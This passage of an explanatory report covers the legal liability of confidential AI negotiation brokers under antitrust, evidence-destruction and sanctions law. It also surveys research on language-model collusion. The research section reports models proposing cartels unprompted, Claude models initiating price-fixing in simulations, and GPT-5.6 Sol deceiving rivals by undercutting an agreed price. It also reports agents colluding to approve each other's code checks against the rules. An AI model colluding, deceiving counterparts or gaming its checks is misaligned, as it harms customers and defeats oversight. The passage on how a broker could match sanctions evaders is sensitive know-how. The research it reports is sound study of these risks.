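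US law can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge if a person believed a fact was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. If Carr's sales director believed the broker was very probably rigging bids and told staff never to ask how it worked, a jury could find that the director knew. Prosecutors would also have to show that Carr took part in the conspiracy, because knowing about it is not enough.

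### Selling a tool or joining a conspiracy

Two Supreme Court cases from the 1940s show how US law draws this line for suppliers. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Court held that people who sold sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers had not joined the distillers' conspiracy merely by selling goods they knew would be used illegally. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Court upheld the conviction of a drug company that had sold a country doctor 5,000 to 6,000 morphine tablets a month, enough for about 400 doses a day, and had encouraged bulk orders with discounts. The Court found that the quantities and sales methods showed that the company both knew about the doctor's illegal trade and promoted it.

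A company that offers a negotiation service to the public is closer to the sugar seller, even if it suspects that a few clients misuse the service. An operator that recruits the three main contractors in a county, promises them higher bids and takes a share of the extra profit is closer to the drug company. Its contract and advertising might prove the case without any record of the sessions.

The developer is usually further removed from the collusion than the operator. If it licenses a general-purpose model to thousands of businesses, it may never learn that one of them runs a broker. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about terrorism, the Supreme Court held that platforms had not aided an attack merely because Islamic State used services they offered to everyone. That reasoning would help a developer in a similar position, but much less if it had trained the model to coordinate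 bids or kept giving the operator special support after receiving clear reports of a cartel.

EU law may hold suppliers liable sooner. The ruling against AC-Treuhand, the Zurich consultancy, shows that a company can be liable for assisting a cartel even if it sells nothing in the cartel's market. According to DLA Piper's *Can GenAI providers bear antitrust liability under EU law?* (2026), an AI provider could be liable if it knew, or should reasonably have known, that competitors were using its system to collude. Signs of awareness, according to the law firm, include licensing a tool to direct competitors so that they can coordinate secretly, ignoring complaints, and internal documents showing that the provider recognised the risk and did nothing. A contract between the provider and its users generally cannot remove this liability. It is unclear whether a provider must build safeguards against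 collusion.

Running a broker in a trusted execution environment (TEE) makes it harder to prove what the operator knew, because the operator can truthfully say that it could not read the sessions. Firms have legitimate reasons to want that protection, so using a TEE should not by itself count as deliberate ignorance. But the operator still chooses the broker's instructions, clients and fees. If the operator's own tests showed the broker arranging bids, being unable to read live sessions would be a weak defence.

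California has made it easier to hold operators liable. Hovenkamp notes that the state's amended antitrust law prohibits distributing a common pricing algorithm if the distributor coerces others into adopting the recommended price. An operator that cut off clients for ignoring its recommended prices could face a claim there.

### What a deleted session leaves behind

A firm that agreed to collude may still hope that nobody can prove it. Deleting the session would remove the best single record, but much of the other evidence would be outside the broker's control.

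| What remains | What it could show | What it might not show |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with the operator | Who used the broker, from when, and what it promised | What each client asked for |
| Payments | Fees linked to profits, or money moving between rivals | Why the money moved |
| Attestation records | Which program ran, and when | What the clients submitted |
| The clients' own prompts and drafts | What a firm wanted and knew | What its rivals wanted |
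| Prices and bids | Whether firms followed a pattern | Whether they had agreed to it |
| Employees | What they asked for, read and suspected | Who else took part |

Attestation records may help investigators establish which program a broker ran, even though the fingerprint in a record cannot be turned back into the program. If investigators found a copy of a bid-rigging program on Brook's laptop, they could compute its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the record. A match would show that this exact program had run, and the time of the session might fall an hour before the county's deadline. This works only if the fingerprint covers the broker's instructions as well as its general software.

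Employees can also report what they know. The CMA now offers leniency to firms that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and rewards of up to £250,000 to people who report illegal cartels.

### When deletion becomes an offence

Businesses may normally delete records they no longer need. In *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of an accounting firm whose staff had shredded papers about the energy company Enron. The Court said that companies commonly adopt document retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government, and that managers do nothing wrong by telling staff to follow a valid policy in ordinary circumstances.

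Once a firm reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must take reasonable steps to keep relevant records, including switching off automatic deletion. If electronic records are lost because it failed to do so, and they cannot be replaced, a federal court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the firm meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the court can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the firm, or decide the case against it.

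Google's internal chat system deleted many conversations after 24 hours, and the company let employees decide what to save even after the lawsuits over its app store had begun. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had intended to keep chats out of the litigation. The judge told the jury it could assume the missing chats would have hurt Google's case, and the jury found against the company.

Destroying evidence can also be a crime. Under one federal statute, anyone who knowingly destroys a record to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not started, faces up to 20 years in prison. If Arden's managers wrote that they had chosen the broker because it would leave nothing for the FBI, prosecutors could argue that each deletion was obstruction. Without such a statement, intent would be hard to prove, since honest clients want deletion too. The defence could also argue that a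 program's temporary memory was never a record.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its turnover for obstructing an inspection. In 2024 it fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because a senior employee deleted WhatsApp messages with a competitor during an inspection.

A court can also order a company to stop deleting records. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, including ones that users had asked it to delete. The order applied for several months. If an operator's attested broker always deletes its sessions, the operator could obey a similar order only by running a different program. The new program would have a new fingerprint, so clients would notice the change and could stop using the broker. The order would not recover sessions already deleted.

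### Are conversations with the broker privileged?

The clients' own prompts may be the most revealing evidence left, so firms will try to keep them from investigators. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation. Courts repeatedly had to apply both rules to AI systems in 2026.

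Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Anthropic's AI model Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. The FBI found about 31 of these documents when it searched his home. Judge Jed Rakoff held in *United States v. Heppner* (2026) that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected them. Privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed disclosure to third parties, including government authorities. The documents were not work product because Heppner had prepared them without his lawyers' direction and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy.

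Other courts have been more protective. Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* (2026) describes rulings in Michigan and Colorado that treated AI programs as tools, so people preparing their own lawsuits did not lose work-product protection by using them. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that courts in Texas and New York reached similar conclusions in June. The Texas case extended the protection to a company in an ordinary commercial dispute. All four cases were civil, and the courts distinguished *Heppner* partly because it was a criminal case in which a defendant with lawyers had acted without them.

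The protective rulings would do little for a cartel because they cover preparation for litigation, which does not include asking a broker to choose the winner of a road contract. An attested broker could resolve Rakoff's objection that the operator might disclose the conversation, but it still would not be a lawyer. Involving a lawyer would not help either, because privilege does not cover communications made to further a crime or fraud.

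Two further rulings suggest that courts will examine closely how people use these tools. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that a judge treated the prompts an expert's team had used to select documents as part of the basis for her opinions, although nobody had kept a complete record of them. In a trademark case, a defendant argued that he had never uploaded Airbnb's confidential files to an AI system because they had stayed on his own drive. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that a magistrate judge ruled against him on 2 December because giving the agent access to the files counted as submitting them under the court's order. The ruling interprets one order, but a court might similarly reject a contractor's claim that it had never sent its cost files anywhere if it had let a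 broker read them.

### Who is exposed in each type of coordination

In requested coordination, Arden, Brook and Carr cannot honestly deny that they agreed. They can escape liability only if the agreement can't be proved, and any of them could provide the proof by confessing. The operator risks liability if it knew about the plan and promoted it or, in the EU, if it knowingly helped. A developer that merely licensed a general-purpose model probably does not.

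The choice of legal system matters most for delegated coordination. Brook asked only for better margins, but it knew that Arden and Carr used the same broker. An EU authority could ask whether Brook should have foreseen that the broker would use Arden's and Carr's figures, and whether it accepted that risk. In the United States, the county would have to show that Brook had committed to a common scheme with its rivals, and carelessness would not be enough. The same facts could therefore lead to a fine in the EU and a dismissal in the United States.

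The operator may face more legal risk than its clients here, because it wrote the instructions and could test how the broker behaved with all three accounts. The developer would come under suspicion if its own tests had shown the model coordinating rivals and it still sold the model for this purpose.

Contractors who coordinate without knowing it have a good defence until they notice. An operator that planned the scheme has a much weaker moral defence, but its legal position is less certain. The AC-Treuhand ruling concerned clients who knew they were colluding, so it does not settle whether an operator can be liable for assisting a cartel whose supposed members know nothing about it. US prosecutors would face the same difficulty under Section 1 and might charge fraud instead. The contractors could also sue the operator for misusing their confidential information.

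### When nobody knew

Responsibility is hardest to assign when a broker starts coordinating on its own. Suppose the operator told it to improve each client's margins, forbade it to share data between accounts, and found nothing wrong in testing. Months later, the broker works out from public bid results which jobs each contractor wants and begins steering its other clients away from them. The county pays more, but no person planned the scheme, knew about it or had any reason to suspect it.

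Existing law barely covers this case. A US court would find no human commitment. The contractors could not reasonably have foreseen the coordination, so the last condition in *VM Remonts* fails. An operator that neither knew nor should have known of the coordination lacks the awareness that EU law requires of a facilitator. An authority could still argue that the operator is answerable for the broker's conduct, as an employer is for an employee's. That might make the operator responsible for the broker's acts, but there would still be no second party that had knowingly coordinated with it.

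The Commission's chief competition economist, Emanuele Tarantino, said that the risk of AI agents colluding on their own initiative requires "serious reflections", according to MLex's *AI agents need close antitrust attention, EU's chief competition economist says*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI and Consumer Markets*, reads a CMA discussion paper as warning that agents could collude or exchange information without any explicit agreement between the people behind them. The CMA says it may be able to remedy coordination through a market investigation, which does not require it to prove that the firms reached an understanding. Such a remedy could change how the market works in future, but it would not establish that anyone had broken cartel law.

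The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has recommended asking whether a firm could reasonably have predicted or prevented its algorithm's behaviour. Authorities would then examine design choices and oversight instead of relying only on evidence of intent. This approach would catch an operator that skipped obvious tests, but not the careful operator in the example.

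The gap should narrow as evidence accumulates. Once researchers have shown that a type of model tends to coordinate its clients, or the county has complained about its bids, an operator that changes nothing can no longer claim it had no reason to suspect coordination. In the EU, that could be enough to make the operator liable if its clients were also colluding. Under Section 1, prosecutors would still have to find people who had agreed.

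## Could a broker help parties evade sanctions?

A company can violate sanctions just by trading with a prohibited partner, whereas a cartel needs an agreement between rivals. Sanctions forbid dealings with named people, companies and governments, and sometimes with almost everyone in a country. Export controls restrict the sale of certain goods and technology, such as advanced chips, depending on who will use them, where and for what. Arden's purchase of crushed stone complied with antitrust law, but the same purchase could be illegal if a sanctioned oligarch owned the quarry.

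No known public enforcement case involves an AI broker. The closest evidence comes from human brokers, freight companies, online platforms and payment networks.

### What confidentiality hides

One side of a deal that evades sanctions may be innocent, whereas members of a cartel usually know they are in one. Suppose Arden wants to sell six old excavators anonymously, because its rivals might conclude from the sale that it is short of money. A trading company makes the best offer through the broker and also wants to stay anonymous. Arden then doesn't know who the buyer is, who owns it, or who will finally use the machines and for what, so it could unknowingly supply a sanctioned army through the trading company.

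Some real sanctions cases involve innocent partners. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that enforces most American sanctions, penalised one person $4,677,552 for dealing in a sanctioned individual's home. According to OFAC's *Civil Monetary Penalty against an Individual* (2025), the person mortgaged the property, renovated it and sold it to "an unwitting third party".

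Both sides may also evade sanctions knowingly. A sanctioned buyer and a supplier willing to break the law could each say so to the broker and ask it to find them a partner.

### What the law forbids

In the United States, OFAC can impose civil penalties without proving fault, so a company can be liable even if it did not know its partner was under sanctions. A criminal conviction requires a wilful violation and carries up to 20 years in prison. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions, also forbids causing a violation. A foreign company can therefore be liable if its deal leads an American bank to process a forbidden payment.

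Several sanctions programmes ban facilitation as well. Under the Iran rules, for example, Americans may not approve, finance or otherwise facilitate a foreign company's deal that they could not lawfully make themselves. If an American operator's broker introduced a German seller of machine parts to an Iranian buyer, the operator could violate this rule without handling the goods or the money.

Sanctions also apply to companies that aren't on any sanctions list. Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities* (2014), a company is blocked if blocked persons own 50% or more of it. Americans must then freeze its property and not deal with it. OFAC adds blocked persons' stakes together, so two with 25% each are enough. Indirect ownership counts too. If a blocked person owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, then B is blocked because A is, even though multiplying the two stakes gives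 only 25%.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most US export controls, adopted a similar ownership rule in 2025 for companies on its own lists. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps that rule on hold until 10 January 2027. For now, a broker has to apply different ownership tests to the two agencies' lists.

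British and EU law cover much of the same ground:

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil liability without fault | Yes | Yes, since June 2022 | No, if the firm neither knew nor had reasonable cause to suspect |
| Helping others | Causing a violation is illegal, and often facilitating one | Circumventing sanctions or enabling a breach is illegal | Knowingly joining in circumvention is illegal, as is knowingly accepting the risk of it |
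| Companies covered through their owners | 50% or more | More than 50%, or control by other means | 50% or more, or control by other means |

Breaching sanctions can also be a crime in the UK. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026) gives maximum prison terms of seven years for breaching financial sanctions and ten for breaching trade sanctions.

Contractors who left the coordination to a shared broker faced more legal risk in the EU than in the United States, because US antitrust law requires a conscious commitment. Under sanctions law, an unknowing broker operator faces more risk in the United States. An operator that could not read its sessions and had no reason to suspect a client would have a defence in the EU. In the United States, its ignorance might reduce a civil penalty but would not prevent one.

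### Two intermediaries that paid

In May 2022 Fracht, a freight company in Houston, urgently needed a plane to take car parts from Mexico to Argentina. It turned to a Mexican broker, who found one run by EMTRASUR, a subsidiary of Venezuela's sanctioned state airline. The contract named EMTRASUR and gave its Venezuelan address, but a Fracht vice-president signed it without checking the sanctions list. Fracht paid $995,000, most of which reached EMTRASUR.

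The plane had belonged to Mahan Air, a sanctioned Iranian airline, and was on the US list under its old tail number. Fracht did not know that Mahan still had an interest in it, or that the crew was Iranian. OFAC (2025) counted both as apparent violations anyway, and Fracht settled for $1,610,775, three-quarters of the maximum. OFAC also found that Fracht had been reckless, so a more careful company would probably have paid less. But hiring a broker did not protect Fracht from liability for facts it did not know.

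Sabre Global Technologies, which runs a platform connecting airlines with travel sellers, is closer to the operator of an AI broker. The UK imposed sanctions on one of its customers, Ural Airlines, on 19 May 2022, and Sabre's lawyers told the company the same day. But its screening software did not automatically alert the compliance team, and the airline kept its access until December. When Sabre's British bank held the airline's payments, Sabre had the airline send a $200 test payment to its American account instead.

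The UK Treasury's sanctions office, OFSI, fined Sabre £1,000,920.59, after a 20% discount for disclosing the matter and settling. It was the office's first penalty for circumvention, according to the UK government's *UK issues largest penalty for financial sanctions breaches*. The government has since said it will double the maximum fine to 100% of a breach's value.

OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) treats access to the platform as an "economic resource", something of value that companies may not provide to a sanctioned person. It warns companies not to assume that software, data services or digital tools fall outside financial sanctions. By the same reasoning, an operator might breach UK sanctions by giving a sanctioned company access to its broker, even if the broker never found that company a deal.

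### How much would a broker add?

A broker can arrange a sale, but someone still has to ship the excavators and pay for them. Customs officers can inspect the shipment, and banks can stop the payment, as Sabre's bank did. The broker's secrecy covers only the session, and the sale still leaves a record in bills of lading, invoices and bank transfers.

Sanctioned governments also have many people helping them evade sanctions. FinCEN (2026), the US Treasury's financial-crimes unit, describes how Iran's Revolutionary Guard relies on exchange houses, front companies and financial facilitators in several countries. An AI broker might add little to such networks, because they already have partners.

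However, the largest recent example shows that banks can process large sums without seeing who is behind the payments. MLex's *A7 Network uses 'constellation' of sub-agents to access financial system, US says* reports that A7, a Russian-backed payments company, uses hundreds of "sub-agents" so that no sanctioned customer appears in the chain of payments. These companies disguise the payments as ordinary trade. A7 claimed a total volume of about $91.5 billion by January 2026. US investigators attributed more than $17 billion to the sub-agents between January 2025 and June 2026, according to *Treasury Sanctions A7 Network, a Russian-Tied Shadow Banking Web Used by Iran* (2026). *Data leak reveals Russian fintech providing sanctions-evasion-as-a-service to launder payments* (Prickett, 2026) reports that billions of dollars went through well-known global banks.

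A broker could make it easier to find a willing partner. A sanctioned buyer can't advertise for suppliers who are prepared to break the law, and each company it approaches may report it. If each has a 5% chance of doing so, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten will. A confidential broker could compare everyone's private answers and introduce only parties that had both said yes, so companies that refused would never learn who had asked. One of the willing parties might still be an undercover investigator, and the broker could not easily tell.

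A broker would help smaller evaders most, because a government can afford a network like A7's but a factory that needs one machine cannot. Matching also matters more when there is nothing to ship. A data centre in one country can rent computing power to a customer in another without any chip crossing a border. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new US rule that requires a licence for the use of certain advanced chips if the data centre provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A broker that matched spare computing power with anonymous customers could make this rule very hard to comply with.

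A confidential broker may do more harm by endangering innocent parties than by helping guilty ones. Fracht's staff ignored the warning signs, but the contract showed them the carrier's name and the plane's tail number. If a broker had withheld both until after payment, even a careful employee would have had nothing to check. Banks and customs might still have noticed, but the employee, who was best placed to question the deal, would have lost the chance to do so before paying.

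### Known to the broker, unknown to each other

The parties can hide their names from each other without hiding them from the broker. Stock exchanges work roughly like this. A buyer of shares doesn't normally learn who sold them, but each side trades through a firm that has checked its customer's identity. An AI broker could require both parties to prove who they are before it looked for a match, and tell each only that the other had passed the identity check.

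Confidentiality may even make these checks easier. A private company may not want to show its shareholder list to a stranger it may never do business with, but it might show the list to a program that deletes it afterwards. The broker would then have more information about the buyer than Arden could have found alone.

Identity checks should use details that are hard to change, such as a company's registration number. Fracht's plane had a new tail number, but the sanctions list also gave the manufacturer's serial number, which had not changed. The broker also needs to know where its clients are. In March 2026 the online brokerage TradeStation agreed to pay $1,110,661 over 481 apparent violations involving customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea (OFAC, *Settlement Agreement*, 2026). TradeStation had stopped using a tool that tested its location checks because it thought the tool did not work. Willkie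 (2026), a law firm, explains that TradeStation's internet and cloud providers had been blocking the tests before they reached its systems. A broker's operator would need to test the whole path a client's connection takes, as well as the program inside the trusted execution environment (TEE).

Ownership is harder to check, even though adding up stakes is simple. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) describes an oligarch who transferred his private jet to a trust for his wife but kept using it, and so still had an interest in the jet. Warning signs include transfers to relatives, sales at odd prices, ownership changes close to the date of the sanctions, and evasive answers. OFAC says that no single sign is decisive and that the advisory lacks the force of law. The law firm Davis Polk argues that the advisory erodes the 50% rule. If so, companies and the broker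 can rely less on a clear numerical test.

A language model could help because it can read a trust deed, ask why the price was so low, and compare the answer with the documents. But forged papers or a well-rehearsed story could fool it, and OFAC could still penalise an American company that relied on the model's approval. Arden should therefore use the broker to negotiate anonymously, so that it doesn't advertise its sale to the whole market, but insist on learning the buyer's name before it signs anything.

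Before matching parties, the broker should also ask what the goods are, where they will end up and who will use them. Selling through a distributor abroad is normal, so the first buyer's address isn't enough. Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) describes a $60,764 settlement by Rice Lake, an American maker of weighing equipment. Its Italian subsidiary had sold goods through a distributor in the United Arab Emirates, knowing that they were going to Iran. A broker that asked about the final destination would have detected that sale if the subsidiary had answered truthfully. If the subsidiary had lied, the broker would have needed another sign, such as an order that didn't fit the distributor's usual business.

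All these checks burden honest clients. In *The Shadow of the Rule*, Kazempour (2026) observes that banks, platforms and other intermediaries almost always enforce sanctions more strictly than the text requires. An operator that can be penalized even when it is not at fault has a reason to do the same, and to turn away people who merely share a name or nationality with someone on a sanctions list.

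A confidential broker has two further problems. The first is that sanctions lists change constantly and can add long-standing customers. Ural Airlines had been Sabre's customer for nearly 15 years when the UK listed it. If the list were part of the attested program, every update would change the program's fingerprint. The broker could instead load a current list at the start of each session, but clients would need proof that the list came from the government and that the operator had not removed a name. The second problem is that an American operator might not be allowed to delete everything, because US rules require anyone who engages in a transaction covered by sanctions regulations to keep full records of it for ten years. The operator could keep each party's verified identity and the results of the checks, encrypted and separate from the negotiation, and still delete the prices and reasons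 that the parties wanted to keep secret.

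## Do current AI models collude, and would one agree to broker a cartel?

Sanctions checks can identify a broker's clients, but whether the broker helps three of them rig a bid depends mostly on the language model inside it. Researchers have run many experiments on whether such models collude, nearly all in simulated markets where each model runs one of several rival firms. The results are indirect evidence about a broker, because it would advise all the rivals at once.

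### Two sellers who never talk

Most of this work builds on *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), in which two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for competing firms whose products cost $1 each to make. In each of 300 rounds, both agents chose a price at the same time, then learned the other's price and their own sales and profit. The agents could not send each other messages. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest cooperating, retaliating or avoiding price wars. Each agent also wrote notes that it could read in the next round.

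A hundred customers chose between the two products, and most preferred the cheaper one. Firm 1's share of them was

share = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the 1 represents the option of buying nothing. If each firm looked only at the current round, both would charge about $1.47, because neither could then gain by changing its price alone. This is the competitive price in the experiment. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge $1.92. At that price each firm earns about $34 a round, but a firm that cut its price to $1.65 would earn about $41, while the other's profit would fall to about $20.

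Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each, and both led to prices above the competitive level. One version told the agents not to do anything that would undermine profitability. Their prices were much higher, sometimes above $1.92, and their profits came close to a monopolist's. The other version noted that charging less than a competitor usually sells more, and prices were lower. GPT-4 got this right even without the reminder, so the wording probably changed what the agents paid attention to rather than what they knew.

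The wording of agents' instructions also mattered in a simulated auction where two agents bid for an item worth the same to both. Agents told that lower bids bring higher profits earned 11.5% of the item's value on average, while those told that higher bids win more often earned 0.6%.

In February 2026 the researchers repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the higher prices. Over 21 runs, the price averaged $1.79 and profits were 22% above the competitive level.

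### High prices and enforced prices

A high price doesn't prove collusion. Two sellers might overcharge because they have misjudged their customers, in which case either could profit by undercutting the other. In a cartel, the threat of punishment deters sellers from doing so.

Fish and colleagues found two signs of this in GPT-4. An agent tended to charge less after its rival had charged less. And when the researchers restarted a run from an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set its next price about 4 cents higher on average.

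Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, show that a seller cutting its price after a rival does is weak evidence of collusion. A seller that cares only about today's profit will also cut its price, by roughly 30% to 45% of the rival's cut, because that is its most profitable response. The open model gpt-oss-20b produced the same kind of correlation when it was told to consider only the current round and so had no reason to punish anyone.

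The paper's test copies a running market, forces one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and compares the other seller's next price in the two versions. If both sellers were charging $1.81 and one is forced down to $1.63, a rival that also drops to $1.63 has matched the whole cut. Of nine models given instructions but no special training, only GPT-5.2 punished the seller that cut its price. It matched the full cut, whereas a seller maximising its current profit would have matched 37% of it.

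Even GPT-5.2 rarely sustained a cartel. Prices looked like a cartel's in only two of eight sessions, and profit averaged 14% above the competitive level, a difference that could be due to chance. Fish and colleagues had reported consistently high prices with the same model and instructions, but their comparable profit figure, 22%, is not far from 14%. Tran and Yu ran fewer sessions than Fish and colleagues and stopped them after 100 to 150 rounds, when prices in some had not yet settled. They also did not test GPT-4, so the agents in the original experiment may really have been punishing each other.

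The other models' high prices looked more like mistakes. Multiplying every amount of money by ten should not change how far prices are above the competitive level, but it did in six of seven tests with open models, apparently because the models anchored on the numbers they were given. Open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses, but none retaliated, so their text was a poor guide to their behavior.

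Tran and Yu also trained small models in the same market. Some trained against a seller that always copied their last price, and others against a seller that kept undercutting them. When the researchers paired these models with copies of themselves, both kinds could earn about 50% more than the competitive profit, at almost identical prices. But the models trained against the copying seller did not respond to a 10% price cut, so undercutting them was profitable. Those trained against the undercutting seller matched the cut, which made undercutting unprofitable in four of nine training runs.

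Customers pay the same in both cases. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that a high price harms customers whatever process produced it. But the distinction helps predict whether the price will last, because one seller trying a discount may bring down a price that nobody enforces.

### Which differences break coordination?

Real competitors rarely run identical software, so Keppo and colleagues varied one thing at a time in a similar market, using a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made an agent patient or impatient by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit, and ran each combination ten times.

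| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one concerned only with the current round | 10% |
| One that sees its rival's past prices, one that does not | 7% |
| A language model and a fixed Q-learning program | 2% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A 32-billion- and a 14-billion-parameter model | 21% |
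| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

In a typical run, the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at $1.60 even when the better-informed rival tried to raise prices, so the rival switched to undercutting it. Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, changed their prices too erratically for the language model to settle on a stable level with them. Pairing a large model with a small one barely affected the price, because the small one followed the large one's lead, but the pair took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. Groups of five sellers never reached stable high prices within 1,000 rounds.

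Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, mixed models from different companies in a market with four sellers. Each was the cheapest its company offered, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. The competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price $2.05. Lee ran 11 combinations 20 times each and scored them by profit:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

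A score of 0 means sellers earned only the competitive profit, and a score of 1 means they earned as much as a monopolist would.

| Four sellers | Average price | Index |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.91 | 0.79 |
| All Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $2.29 | 0.72 |
| All DeepSeek Flash | $1.51 | 0.24 |
| All GPT-5 nano | $2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 0.92 |
| One of each model | $1.41 | 0.02 |

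The GPT-5 nano sellers scored below zero because they usually charged so much that customers left. Sellers in four of the 20 all-Gemini markets made the same mistake. They stayed at $3.00, where each earned less than half the competitive profit, and described this in their notes as a stable, cooperative equilibrium.

Prices depended heavily on the sellers' opening prices. Gemini opened at $3.00 in every run and Claude at $2.50. Both lowered their prices over the first 30 rounds and then mostly stopped reacting to rivals. After that, a seller that had just been undercut lowered its own price in the next round only 18% to 31% of the time, depending on the model. This fits Tran and Yu's finding that high prices often hold without anyone enforcing them. The lack of enforcement also cost Gemini money, since it did the most to keep prices up but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers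 that charged slightly less.

Using different models did not reliably protect customers. The mixed markets averaged 0.31 and the single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could be due to chance. The market with one seller of each model did much worse than average, but that result is not statistically significant after correcting for the seven mixtures Lee tested.

Keppo and colleagues call collusion fragile, while Lee finds that mixing models does little to stop it. These results are mostly compatible because the two studies varied different things. Keppo and colleagues weakened coordination by giving sellers different goals, information or learning methods. But prices stayed high when the team varied only model size, and often stayed high when Lee varied only model brand.

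The effect of adding sellers also seems to depend on the model. Four DeepSeek sellers charged 11% more than the competitive price in Keppo and colleagues' experiment and about 13% more in Lee's, which used a different DeepSeek model. Four Claude sellers charged over 40% more. In a smaller check with GPT-5-mini, Keppo and colleagues found prices 57% above the competitive level when both sellers were patient and 36% above it when only one was. A difference in patience that nearly restores competition between two weak models may therefore have much less effect between stronger ones.

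### When the sellers can talk

US law punishes agreements, so the experiments in which models can send messages come closest to a real cartel. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, an informal online study, ran an eight-round auction with three sellers and three buyers, all language models with the goal of maximising their profit. They could message one another privately, and their instructions did not mention coordination.

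The study tested 13 models that were current in mid-2025, and all of them used the messages to form cartels in some games. Sellers agreed on minimum prices and took turns winning. One GPT-4o seller proposed asking 70 while its rival asked 71, then swapping in the next round. OpenAI's o3 read the records and scored each game out of ten for illegality. The share of games scoring at least seven ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4, with Claude Opus 4 at 36% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 39%.

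These percentages are rough. The grader, o3, was also one of the models tested, and it scored conduct, not how much prices rose. Some of the high-scoring cases were deals between a seller and a buyer, which would be ordinary bargaining in most markets, but here they bypassed a sealed-bid auction. The instructions also told each agent that it was only an execution algorithm and that others handled risk checks, which may have discouraged it from considering the law. Still, the quoted messages between sellers leave little doubt that many models will propose a cartel without being asked. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), GPT-4.1 sellers likewise coordinated more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers and consistently charged above the competitive price.

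Newer models have done the same in simulations by Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the company's test, in which a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. In another version, several models run competing machines. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals in February 2026 and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

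The model's instructions may partly explain this. Manthorpe (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model was told to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. A firm might well give its pricing agent a similar goal, but a broker's operator would have less reason to.

The models did not always keep their agreements. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a July 2026 test with three competing machines in which the models could email one another under pseudonyms. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50. After they agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

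Tran and Yu saw a milder version of this in a simulated financial market. When they let traders running on the small model Qwen3-8B send one message per round, the traders proposed acting together in about four in five messages. They never threatened to punish a trader for deviating, and none reacted when one did. Communication seems to make it much easier to reach an agreement, but the members still need some way to enforce it.

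### Does coordination outlast its cause?

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether models keep coordinating after circumstances change, using a code-checking task rather than a market. Two agents each checked a separate piece of code for bugs, then approved or rejected the other's finding. They were allowed to approve only after reading the complete log of the other's check. The log was always too long to send, so following the rule meant rejecting everything. But the agents earned points for correct verdicts, and approving usually earned points, so pairs began approving each other's findings anyway. Cahyono saved 45 pairs at that stage, 15 for each of three models, and continued each pair under several conditions.

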